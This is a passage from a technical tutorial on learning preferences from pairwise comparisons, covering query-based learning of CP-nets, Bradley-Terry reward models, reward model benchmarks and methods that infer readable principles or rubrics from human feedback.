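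The robot owner's lexicographic order needs three weak constraints, with injury at the highest level, lateness at the next and a broken parcel at the lowest. Putting the three at the same level, with weights of 4, 3 and 2, gives the additive utility from the previous section. A constraint can also cover a combination, such as being on time when somebody is hurt. The language therefore allows both exceptions and trade-offs. But, like a utility function, weak constraints cannot leave two worlds incomparable.

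To handle noise, ILASP can attach a penalty to each example and then look for the program that minimises its own length plus the penalties for the examples it gets wrong. The same scoring works for preference rules if the length of a rule is the number of features it mentions. Suppose there are twenty features and the learner has 20 different swaps of f1, of which 18 agree with f1 ≻ ¬f1 and two are slips. With a penalty of 10 per error, the single rule f1 ≻ ¬f1 scores 1 + 20 = 21. A theory that memorises every swap makes no errors, but each of its 20 rules mentions all twenty features, so it scores 400. The penalty would have to be about 200 per error before this theory scored better than the single rule.

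Choosing the penalty means deciding in advance how reliable the answers are. If the penalty is too low, the learner treats real exceptions as mistakes, and if it is too high, the learner adds rules to fit mistakes. In the robot's case, an owner who almost never mentions accidents may provide only one or two comparisons in which being late is better, and a learner that keeps its theory short would tend to discard them.

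A Bayesian learner gives each possible theory a probability and updates it after each answer, so a few surprising answers make a theory less probable without ruling it out. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive preference elicitation under noisy preference models*, point out that this approach handles noise but can be too slow to use while somebody waits for the next question, and they propose an efficient non-Bayesian method instead. The Bayesian approach also requires the designer to assume a probability for each theory before the first answer.

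## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A learner that can question the owner can ask about a swap whenever it needs one, instead of waiting for one to appear in the data. Suppose there are twenty features, the owner has a fixed preferred value for each, and the learner can use only swaps. A learner that draws pairs of worlds at random needs about 3.8 million pairs on average to see a swap of every feature, while one that chooses its pairs needs only 20. This advantage shrinks when the preference about one feature can depend on many others, and it can disappear when there is no limit on these dependencies.

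### Membership and equivalence queries

Dana Angluin's framework for learning from questions allows two kinds of question. In one, the membership query, the learner asks the owner, "Do you prefer this world to that one?" The query is named for testing whether an ordered pair of worlds is a member of the owner's preference relation. A "no" may mean only that the owner has no preference, so the learner can also ask the reverse question or let the owner answer "incomparable."

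In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete theory, and the owner either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a pair of worlds on which the theory and the owner's preferences differ. No owner could check a ranking of a million worlds, so Koriche and Zanuttini suggest two substitutes. The learner can search a stock of ranked pairs for one that its theory gets wrong, or it can act on its theory until the owner makes a choice that contradicts the theory. Alanazi and colleagues doubt that equivalence queries match any real application. A shop's recommender system is meant to predict which product a customer likes best, whereas a theory passes an equivalence query only if it gets every pair right.

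### Deleting the rules that answers refute

Sachdev uses membership queries with three possible answers: yes, no and incomparable. The learner looks for the short rules described earlier, which state either the better value of a feature or a priority between two features, under a condition of at most k other features. It starts with all such rules, including those that contradict each other, and works through them as follows:

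1. Take a statement and its opposite, such as f1 ≻ ¬f1 and ¬f1 ≻ f1, with every permitted condition.
2. Ask about two worlds that differ only in the features the statement mentions.
3. If the owner prefers one world, delete every rule that puts the other first. If the owner finds them incomparable, delete every rule that ranks them either way.
4. Ask again with different values for the remaining features, then move on to the next statement.

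In step 4, Sachdev first makes all the remaining features false, then makes them true one at a time, then two at a time, and so on up to k − 1, and finally makes them all true. Every permitted condition therefore holds in at least one question. With ten features and k = 2, this takes 11 questions for each of the 10 features and 10 for each of the 90 possible trade-offs, or 1,010 in total. Sachdev's formula gives a lower number because it omits the questions with a single true feature. The bound for random pairs in the same language was about 184,000.

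Sachdev claims that the method learns the theory with "complete accuracy" if all the owner's rules are within the length limit. This is false even for three features and k = 1. Let f1 mean wearing a raincoat, f2 that it is raining and f3 that it is a weekday, and suppose that somebody prefers the coat exactly when it rains. The learner starts with ten rules about the coat, five in favour and five against. Each set of five has one unconditional rule and one for each of the conditions f2, ¬f2, f3 and ¬f3. Sachdev's list contains only the first two questions in this table.

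| Question | Preferred world | Rules deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or 000 (dry weekend) | 000 | Coat always, coat if dry, coat at weekends |
| 111 or 011 (rainy weekday) | 111 | No coat always, no coat if it rains, no coat on weekdays |
| 110 or 010 (rainy weekend) | 110 | No coat at weekends |
| 101 or 001 (dry weekday) | 001 | Coat on weekdays |

After two questions, the learner still has four rules: coat if it rains, coat on weekdays, no coat if dry and no coat at weekends. These rules are inconsistent, because on a rainy weekend f2 → (f1 ≻ ¬f1) ranks 110 above 010, while ¬f3 → (¬f1 ≻ f1) ranks 010 above 110. The learner could not separate the effect of rain from that of weekdays because the questions covered only a rainy weekday and a dry weekend. Asking about a rainy weekend and a dry weekday removes the two false rules and leaves the two correct ones.

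The same weakness affects larger values of k. Sachdev's questions test each rule in at least one context, meaning a set of values for the remaining features, but a false rule may pass there and fail in another context. To be sure of deleting it, the learner needs a question that satisfies both its condition and the condition of a correct rule that contradicts it. Each condition has at most k features, so questions that cover every combination of values of any 2k features are enough. Sachdev's list does this if the learner chooses the questions using 2k in place of k. With ten features and conditions of up to two features, the total rises from 1,010 questions to 9,770, still far below 184,000.

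Alanazi and colleagues call a set of contexts with this kind of coverage a universal set. Their example for three remaining features is 000, 101, 011 and 110. Any two of the three positions show all four combinations of values, so asking about four of the eight contexts covers every pair of features. For a fixed pattern size, the size of the smallest universal set grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

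This repair assumes that the owner's short rules rank every pair the learner asks about. Suppose instead that someone prefers f1 when at least one other feature is true, but has no preference about f1 when all the others are false. Only a question in the all-false context can refute the unconditional rule f1 ≻ ¬f1, and a small universal set may not include that context.

Even a correct result can contain many redundant rules. If the owner always prefers f1, no answer refutes any conditional version of f1 ≻ ¬f1. With ten features and k = 2, the learner keeps 163 rules when one would be enough. Sachdev mentions that a further step would have to remove the redundant rules before anyone could tell which features a preference depends on.

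### The cost of ignoring long conditions

Sachdev ignores conditions with more than k features because each added feature halves the number of arrows a rule yields. To estimate the loss, let g(i) be the number of the owner's rules whose condition has i features. The estimated error is then the share of arrows that come from the ignored rules:

error = Σ g(i) × 2^(N−i) for i from k + 1 to N, divided by the same sum for i from 1 to N

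Sachdev works this out for three assumptions about g and gets 1/2^k each time. That is correct if there are equally many rules of every length. In the other two cases, where the number of rules grows with i or with i², he drops a factor that appears in his sums. The table gives the values for a large number of features.

| Number of rules with i conditions | Error | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
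| Constant | 1/2^k | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Proportional to i | (k + 2)/2^(k+1) | 31% | 11% | 3.5% |
| Proportional to i² | ((k + 2)² + 2)/(6 × 2^k) | 56% | 27% | 11% |

A single rare exception has little effect on this measure, but many of them together can account for more than half of an owner's preferences. In the last row, k has to rise to 7 before the error falls below 12.5%, the figure Sachdev's formula gives for k = 3.

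The estimate also assumes that ignoring a long rule does not harm the shorter ones. Sachdev's example is an owner who prefers f1 to f2, but reverses that preference when f3, f4, f5 and f6 are all true. He expects a learner with k = 3 to miss the exception and return f1 ≻ f2. But his list always includes the context where every remaining feature is true. The exception applies there, so the learner deletes f1 ≻ f2 because of the owner's answer. With six features, the learner ends up with the correct rule ¬f6 → (f1 ≻ f2) and the false rule f3∧f4∧f5 → (f2 ≻ f1), which contradict each other when f3, f4 and f5 are true and f6 is false.

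If the exception instead required f6 to be false, none of the questions would test it, and the learner would return f1 ≻ f2 with no sign that the exception was missing. A designer who knows of a rare but important situation, such as an accident, should therefore ask about it directly, however few worlds it covers.

Sachdev extends the method to rules such as f1 ≻ f2∧f3 by splitting them into rules whose two sides mention the same features. He reuses the error estimate unchanged, including its mistake.

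### Why counterexamples alone are not enough

Koriche and Zanuttini proved that a learner cannot efficiently identify acyclic CP-nets from equivalence queries alone, even if every counterexample is a swap. Their argument uses an owner who always gives the least helpful counterexample. For example, if there are 1,024 features and f1 is better only when ten particular other features are all true, there are about 3 × 10^23 ways to choose those ten.

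If the learner proposes a net in which f1 is never better, the owner can reply that f1 is better when everything else is true. This holds whichever ten features matter, so the reply rules out none of the possibilities. If the learner proposes a net in which f1 is better under some condition, the owner can pick a context that meets the condition but has only 20 true features, and reply that f1 is not better there. This rules out only the choices in which all ten features are among those 20, which is fewer than one in 10^18. The argument works for any net with up to about a million rules and parent links. A learner that relies on counterexamples therefore has no guarantee that they will be informative, although real owners do not set out to be unhelpful.

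Membership queries solve this problem by letting the learner find out why two answers differ. Suppose the owner prefers f1 in one context and ¬f1 in another. At least one feature that differs between the contexts must be a parent of f1. The learner builds a new context that takes the values of half of these features from one context and the rest from the other, then asks about f1 again. The answer shows which half to search next, so each question halves the number of candidates.

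Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm starts with an empty net. Each counterexample gives it either a new table entry or a reason to search for a new parent. If the owner's smallest net has r table entries and e links from parents to children, the algorithm needs at most

r + e + 1 equivalence queries and e × ⌈log₂N⌉ membership queries

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In their example of the household robot that picks evening clothes, there are six features, but the owner's preferences involve only the jacket, trousers and shirt, with six table entries and two links. The robot therefore needs at most nine equivalence queries and six membership queries. If her wardrobe had 1,000 features and she still cared about the same three, it would need at most nine and 20.

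In the paper's example, a robot lays out an outfit, and if its owner dislikes it, she changes one item before she leaves. Her change gives the robot a counterexample that is a swap (a pair of outfits that differ in one item), and the next morning the robot asks her a few questions. This works well for clothes, but a delivery robot that learned this way would discover its owner's wishes about accidents only after handling one badly. With membership queries, the robot can ask about an accident that has not happened.

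### Asking only about pairs of worlds

Alanazi and colleagues do without equivalence queries. Their simplest algorithm learns CP-nets in which each feature has at most one parent. For each feature, it asks about one swap with all other features false and another with all of them true, the same two contexts as in the raincoat example. If the answers are the same, the feature has no parent. If they differ, the algorithm uses binary search to find the parent.

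Take the robot's owner, who wants nobody hurt and the parcel intact, and wants the robot to be on time only if nobody is hurt:

1. For safety, the owner prefers 100 to 000 and 111 to 011. The answers agree, so f1 has no parent.
2. For the parcel's condition, the owner prefers 001 to 000 and 111 to 110, so f3 has no parent either.
3. For punctuality, the owner prefers 000 to 010 but 111 to 101, so the parent of f2 is either f1 or f3.
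4. The learner asks about 110 and 100, where nobody is hurt but the parcel is broken. The owner prefers 110, as in the case where the parcel was intact, so f1 is the parent.

That makes seven questions, compared with 12 swaps. In general, the algorithm needs about 2N + e × log₂N questions. With ten features and one exception, it needs at most 24, although there are 5,120 swaps. If the owner may have no preference about some features and can only answer yes or no, the learner has to ask each question in both directions, which doubles the count.

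This count grows in proportion to N, whereas Koriche and Zanuttini's grows only with the logarithm of N. If an owner has no preferences, a learner that can make equivalence queries proposes the empty net and finishes after one question, while a learner limited to membership queries has to ask about every feature before it can be sure.

To allow up to k parents per feature, Alanazi and colleagues replace the two opening contexts with a universal set that covers every combination of values of any k features. If all the answers about a feature agree, it has no parents. Otherwise, the learner finds one parent by halving, groups the answers by that parent's value, and looks for disagreements within each group. Covering k features is enough because the learner asks further questions to identify which parent is responsible; the repaired pruning method covers 2k. In their example with four features,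 at most two parents each and three links in total, the learner needs at most 22 questions out of 32 possible swaps.

Large problems require many questions. For 800 features with up to three parents each, Alanazi and colleagues cite an explicit universal set of 800 contexts. Using it for every feature would take 640,000 questions before any search for parents. Smaller sets exist, but no method can guarantee an exact answer with fewer than 6,400 questions.

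That lower limit comes from the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs to identify the hardest theory in a hypothesis space. A learner that does not know the theory cannot guarantee finishing in fewer questions than that. With three features and no limit on parents, seven examples can identify a net with as many parents as possible, while a net with no parents needs all 12 swaps. The simpler net takes more examples because any omitted swap might be an exception. With ten features and still no limit on parents, a learner may have to ask about all 5,120 swaps to confirm that an owner makes no exceptions. Choosing questions well therefore requires a justified limit on how complicated the exceptions can be.

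### Missing and wrong answers

A single wrong answer can cause many errors in a learner that treats every answer as correct. Suppose there are ten features, and somebody always prefers f1 to be true but gives the wrong answer when the other nine are all true. The one-parent algorithm then assigns f1 a parent, because repeatedly halving the set of candidates always leaves one feature. The learned table is wrong for 256 of the 512 swaps of f1. Repeating the two questions that differ only in the new parent would be a sensible check each time one is found.

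Repeating a question helps only if the person does not make the same mistake twice. Alanazi and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a person always gives the same answer to the same question, so their learner asks about neighbouring contexts instead. It repeats the original swap with one other feature changed each time, then takes the majority answer. With ten features there are nine such neighbours. If the swapped feature, f1, has at most one parent, the correct answer should change for at most one of the nine. The method is guaranteed to work if no more than two of the nine answers are wrong, or if no more than six are missing and the rest are right.

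When answers may be wrong, this method replaces every question with nine. If answers can be missing but not wrong, the learner needs the extra questions only when the owner does not reply. The vote can also get complicated exceptions wrong. If an exception depends on five of the nine other features, changing any one of those five means the exception no longer applies, so five of the nine neighbours have the opposite answer and the vote overrules a correct reply. Alanazi and colleagues show that, with no limit on the number of parents, even one missing or wrong answer can make exact learning impossible, because a table entry may apply to only one swap.

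*Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* (Labernia, Yger, Mayag and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that accounts for contradictory answers while searching for the features that condition others. The paper reports that the algorithm is efficient on synthetic and real data. When answers contradict each other, accounting for the contradictions is a more realistic aim than exact identification, because no single network can fit them all.

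### An experiment with arbitrary pairs

The learner in *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, by Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, first asks a general question about each feature, such as whether a guitar buyer usually prefers red or gold. The answers give a default table for every feature. The learner then asks about randomly chosen pairs of complete worlds, which need not be swaps, and the user can prefer either one or neither.

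For each feature, the learner looks for a table that fits the answers so far, first with no parents, then with one, and so on up to a limit. It accepts a table once it has q relevant comparisons that do not contradict it. If it finds none, it keeps the default, so it always returns a net. Drawing pairs that agree on all the features already settled gave slightly better results than drawing pairs without this restriction.

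Guerin and colleagues simulated users by generating random CP-nets and having a program answer questions according to each one. They then compared the learned net with the original, averaging over 30 trials. The table shows their results for nets with as many links as features and at most five parents per feature. The percentages cover only pairs that the original net ranks.

| Features | q | Same ranking | Reversed | Left open |
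|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 6 | 20 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 8 | 10 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 8 | 20 | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| 10 | 10 | 65% | 2% | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| 12 | 10 | 65% | 2% | 34% |
| 12 | 20 | 42% | 1% | 58% |

The learned nets rarely reversed a ranking, but the larger ones left many pairs unranked. This is partly because working out whether a CP-net ranks one world above another is hard in general, so the experiment used a quicker test that reports no preference more often, especially when there are many features.

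Asking more questions did not always help. With 12 features, doubling q from 10 to 20 reduced agreement from 65% to 42%. Guerin and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting and find that 8 to 14 comparisons per feature often work best. But the share of reversed pairs also fell, so the learner left more pairs undecided and ranked fewer of them wrongly. The higher setting might therefore suit a robot that asks its owner about undecided pairs, and the lower setting one that has to guess.

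The experiment also tested the learner with too low a limit on parents. For densely connected nets with seven features and up to five parents per feature, agreement was 90% with the correct limit, 70% with a limit of four and 44% with a limit of three. Reversals stayed at 2% to 3%, so when the learner failed to agree with the original net, it mostly left the pair open. The scores omit pairs that the original net leaves open, so they do not count preferences the learner invented. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, and Guerin and colleagues leave inconsistent answers for later work.

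### Planning the questions

Swaps are a good place to start, because they are easier for people to judge and each one tests a single table entry. But they cannot show whether one feature matters more than another, because only one feature changes at a time. The seven questions to the robot's owner do not determine how 100 compares with 011, so the learner has to ask about that pair directly and needs a language that can express the answer.

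The learner can reasonably ask about swaps first, then about pairs that differ in two features, and finally about a few larger trade-offs that could affect what the system does. Keeping the other features the same makes each answer easier to interpret. But the learner should ask some questions again in different contexts, chosen so that no two features always change together. Otherwise it will repeat the mistake in the raincoat example.

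An exact algorithm stops when only one theory within its limits fits the answers, but those limits may exclude the correct theory. The learner can therefore test the finished theory on new random pairs. A theory that is wrong on more than 5% of pairs has less than a 5% chance of getting 59 independent test pairs right, so 59 correct predictions in a row are good evidence that the error rate is at most 5%. If the theory gets a pair wrong, the learner should correct the theory and start a fresh test.

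Such a test can easily miss a rare exception. If an exception applies only when eight particular features have certain values, 59 random contexts have about a 21% chance of including a case where it applies. The designer should set aside some questions for situations where a mistake would be costly, and should not stop just because the random test has gone well.

An answer of "incomparable" deletes rules in both directions and also rules out any chain of preferences between the two worlds. Suppose the robot's owner prefers 101 to 001 but finds 101 and 011 incomparable. Then the owner cannot prefer 001 to 011, because by transitivity they would also prefer 101 to 011. So the learner can conclude, without asking the owner to compare 001 and 011, that this owner does not prefer the robot to be late when somebody is hurt and the parcel is intact.

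That conclusion is safe only if the owner meant "incomparable". They may choose the same answer because they find the worlds equally good, do not understand the question, or want to move on. Guerin and colleagues treat a user's inability to state a preference as incomparability, whereas Alanazi and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a missing answer and ask about neighbouring contexts. A questionnaire should offer "equally good", "cannot compare" and "skip" as separate answers, and the learner should delete nothing when the owner skips a question.

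## How AI developers learn preferences from human comparisons

AI developers also use ranked pairs to predict how people would rank new pairs, but they rarely start with a list of features or end with a set of rules. The table shows how the parts of the two problems correspond.

| Preference theory | Current practice |
|---|---|
| World | An AI system's answer to a prompt, or a clip of its behaviour |
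| Ranked pair | A prompt with two answers, one marked as better |
| Agent | Human raters, or a language model acting as a rater |
| Preference rules | A reward model, usually a neural network that scores answers |
| Membership query | A new pair sent to a rater |
| Graph error | Pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons, because nobody knows the full graph |

Current practice has no equivalent of "all else being equal". Two answers to a prompt rarely differ in only one way. One may be longer, politer and more accurate than the other, so the network has to learn from many comparisons which difference mattered.

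An influential early example used behaviour instead of text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips from Atari games and robot simulations, and trained a network to give higher scores to the behaviour people preferred. People could also mark two clips as equally good or as incomparable. The researchers split ties evenly between the two clips and left incomparable pairs out of the training data.

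### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The robot's owner has weights of 4, 2 and 1 for safety, punctuality and an intact parcel. A safe delivery that arrives late with a damaged parcel (100) scores 4, and a punctual delivery with an intact parcel but an injury (011) scores 3. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that the owner will choose 100 in 73% of cases. If punctuality had a weight of 2.9, the gap would be 0.1 and the prediction would be 52%.

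A reward model replaces these three weights with a neural network that reads the prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training on a ranked pair takes three steps:

1. The network scores the chosen answer and the rejected one separately.
2. The program subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's and computes the loss, ln(1 + e^(−gap)).
3. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, which widens the gap.

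| Gap | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss | Pairwise accuracy counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | Correct |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.64 | Correct |
| −0.1 | 48% | 0.74 | Wrong |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | Wrong |

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a reward model can have higher accuracy than another but also a higher loss. Suppose one model ranks nine pairs out of ten correctly, with a gap of 0.1 on every pair, and another ranks eight correctly, with a gap of 1 on every pair. The first is more accurate, but its average loss is 0.65, compared with 0.51 for the second.

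A gap of 1 is also the best fit if 73 out of 100 raters choose the first answer. The gap therefore does not distinguish a mild preference that everybody shares from a strong one that a quarter of people reject. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise the model for assuming a single true ranking and treating disagreement as noise. The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change the predictions, so the comparisons do not show whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

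*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from the assumption that adding an option never changes the ratio between the chances of choosing any two of the others. This assumption fails when options are near-duplicates. If people choose evenly between tea and coffee, adding a second brand of coffee may split the coffee drinkers, making tea twice as popular as the first brand.

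### What a single score cannot express

Like any utility function, a reward model's score cannot leave a pair open. Equal scores cannot represent openness, because equality is transitive and openness is not.Treating a pair as open when its two scores differ by at most some threshold t cannot reproduce even the robot owner's theory of three goals.

Under that theory, 110 beats 100 and 011 beats 001, but neither 110 nor 100 is ranked against 011 or 001. The two rankings require

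r(110) − r(100) > t and r(011) − r(001) > t

so r(110) + r(011) − r(100) − r(001) must be more than 2t. But 110 against 001 and 011 against 100 are open, which requires

r(110) − r(001) ≤ t and r(011) − r(100) ≤ t

and these add up to at most 2t for the same sum. No set of scores meets both requirements, whatever the threshold.

The model also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If raters prefer 100 to 010, 010 to 001, and 001 to 100, the three score differences add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. When the three comparisons are equally common in the data, the loss is lowest if all three worlds have the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, although the raters were unanimous about each.

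Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a General Preference Model that can represent cycles. It gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each answer a has two numbers, x and y, and the preference for a over b is

s(a ≻ b) = x(a)y(b) − y(a)x(b)

The same S-shaped formula then turns s into a probability. If every answer has the same y, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Three answers placed evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a cycle, in which each answer beats the next with a probability of 70%. The network still processes each answer only once. Other models that can represent cycles take two answers together as input, so they have to process every pair, and their output can depend on which answer comes first.

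Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four data sets they had built to contain cycles. It predicted 100% of the preferences, compared with 50% to 62.9% for Bradley-Terry models. Three of the four Bradley-Terry figures were above 61%, although the researchers describe the result as no better than guessing. Any score can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so those three figures are close to the highest possible if each cycle supplies all three comparisons. Because the researchers constructed the cycles, the experiment does not show how common cycles are in ordinary feedback.

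The gains were smaller on RewardBench, a standard test whose pairs were not chosen for their cycles. With the best of several vector sizes for each network, the average rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for a network with two billion parameters and from 90.6% to 91.9% for one with eight billion. Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train language models. The General Preference Model led to more wins against GPT-4-turbo in all 12 settings they compared, but the answers were also longer, and after a correction for length it did worse in 10 of the 12.

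The model gives every pair a probability, so it has no separate output for "incomparable". It can give 50% to any set of pairs, including the pattern that a score with a threshold cannot represent. A designer could read 50% as "open", but the training data would have to include open pairs, and 50% could also mean that raters were evenly split.

### How developers test reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model gives its highest score to the only right answer among four answers to a prompt. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. This test is harder than ranking pairs. A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly would pick the right answer only 51% of the time if its errors were independent.

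The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The prompts cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties between answers. Most of the labels come from checks on the answers rather than raters' tastes. For example, a program can check whether an answer avoids the letter u as instructed, while two language models must agree on whether a factual answer is correct.

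The ties are the closest thing in the benchmark to the open pairs of a preference theory. An AI system asked to name a colour of the rainbow can give seven equally good answers. The reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. Unlike ordinary pairwise accuracy, this test penalises a reward model for scoring equally good answers far apart. But ties make up only 102 of the prompts, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes them because they do not fit its evaluation method.

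The best reward model in the 2025 comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but 66.3% on following precise instructions. Researchers have not settled on one successor, and *EnGRICH* (2026) reports results on seven benchmarks. One of them, RM-Bench, tests whether a reward model can score answers on their substance despite an attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces RM-Bench scores for two Skywork models. The older one, with 27 billion parameters, gets 42.1% on the hardest comparisons, which is worse than guessing. The newer one, with eight billion, gets 93.5% on those comparisons and 96.0% on average.

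Predicting which answer a person chose is harder. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models with human votes, leaving out ties. The proprietary model predicted the winner in 87.5% of the mathematics pairs and in 71.5% to 74.2% of pairs in the other three categories. The public model's accuracy ranged from 57.3% on coding to 70.8% on mathematics. The coding figure comes from only 195 pairs, so its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 64%.

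Some of this shortfall may arise because people disagree with each other, and no model can reliably predict their votes when they do. Accuracy figures should therefore appear with the rate of human agreement. Of the seven benchmarks in *EnGRICH*, one (HREF) measures agreement with human raters, on 1,452 pairs, and the other six measure accuracy. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with a choice between two poems. RewardBench 2 mostly tests questions that have right answers, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a model predicts preferences in matters of taste.

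Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict how well reward models work in practice. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. They also trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, and the scores predicted those results poorly. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similar results, and some with high scores did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

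Newer benchmarks cover narrower uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has 2,830 cases in which the better answer is the one that meets a particular user's needs. Five annotators and a final checker reviewed the answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models on legal questions and checks the rankings by having the models pick the best of four answers on two other legal tests. The average score was 51.0 without a reward model, 51.5 with a lower-ranked one and 52.4 with a higher-ranked one. This order matches the benchmark's ranking, but with only 50 questions from each test, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

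### Principles inferred from comparisons

Other methods return something that a person can read. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles that allows a language model to reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each comparison and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
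2. The program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the comparisons and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or is not relevant.
5. The program discards principles that do not help or that apply to less than 10% of the data, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

Like a preference rule, a principle covers some pairs and leaves others open. The last step favours broad principles. In 1,000 comparisons, a principle that applies to 900 and is right 57% of the time earns 126 points, while one that applies to 120 and is right 90% of the time earns 96. If accidents were rare in the data, the 10% limit would also remove the robot owner's rule about stopping to help.

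Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. They used 65 comparisons to find principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o already agreed with most human choices, and the principles made little difference. The researchers then reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with them. When the researchers used 324 comparisons for each part, it agreed with 34% without principles and 61% with them.

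This shows that the principles carried some information about the reversed labels but lost some too. Simply reversing GPT-4o's answers would have given about 73% in the smaller test and 66% in the larger one.

The experiment also shows that how well the principles work depends on which model applies them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels when it used principles that GPT-4o had written. Clifford and colleagues found that two ways of applying the same principles disagreed, which points to the same problem. Every reader derives the same arrows from a rule such as f1 ≻ ¬f1, but judges can interpret "select the more polite output" differently.

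One principle the method found, choosing the overly long answer, matched about 57% of the choices it applied to in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, and PRISM, a data set with raters from many countries. Findeis and colleagues caution that a principle may fit people's choices without being the reason for them, and that several lists of principles may fit equally well. They also produced lists of three principles for individual users from as few as nine comparisons. They had no comparisons left over to test these lists, so the lists may describe only the comparisons used to produce them.

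### Rubrics with learned weights

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. Some methods use a new rubric for each prompt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes two language models that learn together from comparisons. One writes the rubric and the other uses it to choose between the answers. Both are rewarded when the choice matches the human label, even if the rubric doesn't state the human's actual reasons.

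A single rubric for all prompts is closer to a preference theory. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) first writes criteria for individual comparisons and then compresses them into a small core set, without training a network. This resembles Sachdev's merging of single arrows into rules, except that the merged criteria are sentences and may cover pairs that the original criteria did not. Redundancy is a problem here too, and *CDRRM* (2026) criticises earlier methods for producing overlapping criteria.

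*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) learns a general rubric for judging images that an AI system makes from written descriptions. It weights each criterion by logistic regression, which uses the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, and adds a penalty for the total size of the weights. A criterion keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, so most of the candidates drop out. The resulting rubric is an additive utility with readable features. Like the additive utilities discussed earlier, it cannot express an exception unless one of the criteria states it.

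Evidence that rubrics improve accuracy is mixed. *C2* (2026) starts from 5,000 comparisons and trains a judge on both helpful and misleading rubrics. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it reaches an average accuracy of 78.5%, the same as a judge that uses rubrics from a model four times as large. In *LegalRewardBench*, however, rubrics written by language models did not consistently help, probably because they were more generic than the rubrics people wrote for each legal task.

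Fixed rubrics can also become outdated as the AI system changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing the system's new answers. It reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

### Readable features in feedback data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first look for features, then fit the preferences. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active features, then learns 32 features of these differences, about four of which are active in any pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's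 chance of winning when the two answers are equally long.

Developers can check which preferences a data set could reveal before they pay anyone for ratings, because the check does not depend on which answers people preferred. For example, if both answers in every pair took a secular view, the data could not show whether people prefer secular or traditional answers.

Across seven data sets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the chance that the method gives the first answer a higher probability of winning in a random pair where it won than in a random pair where it lost, so guessing scores 0.5. A reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766. To check the feature descriptions, the researchers compared them with reasons raters had written for 5,000 choices. At least one active feature matched the reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features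 picked at random from the inactive ones.

The features revealed that preference data sets conflict over refusals. On LMArena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, answering a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered that chance by 14 points. Developers often combine such data sets. In a preference theory, the conflict could appear as two contradictory rules. A reward model trained on the combined data returns only a score, which doesn't show the conflict.

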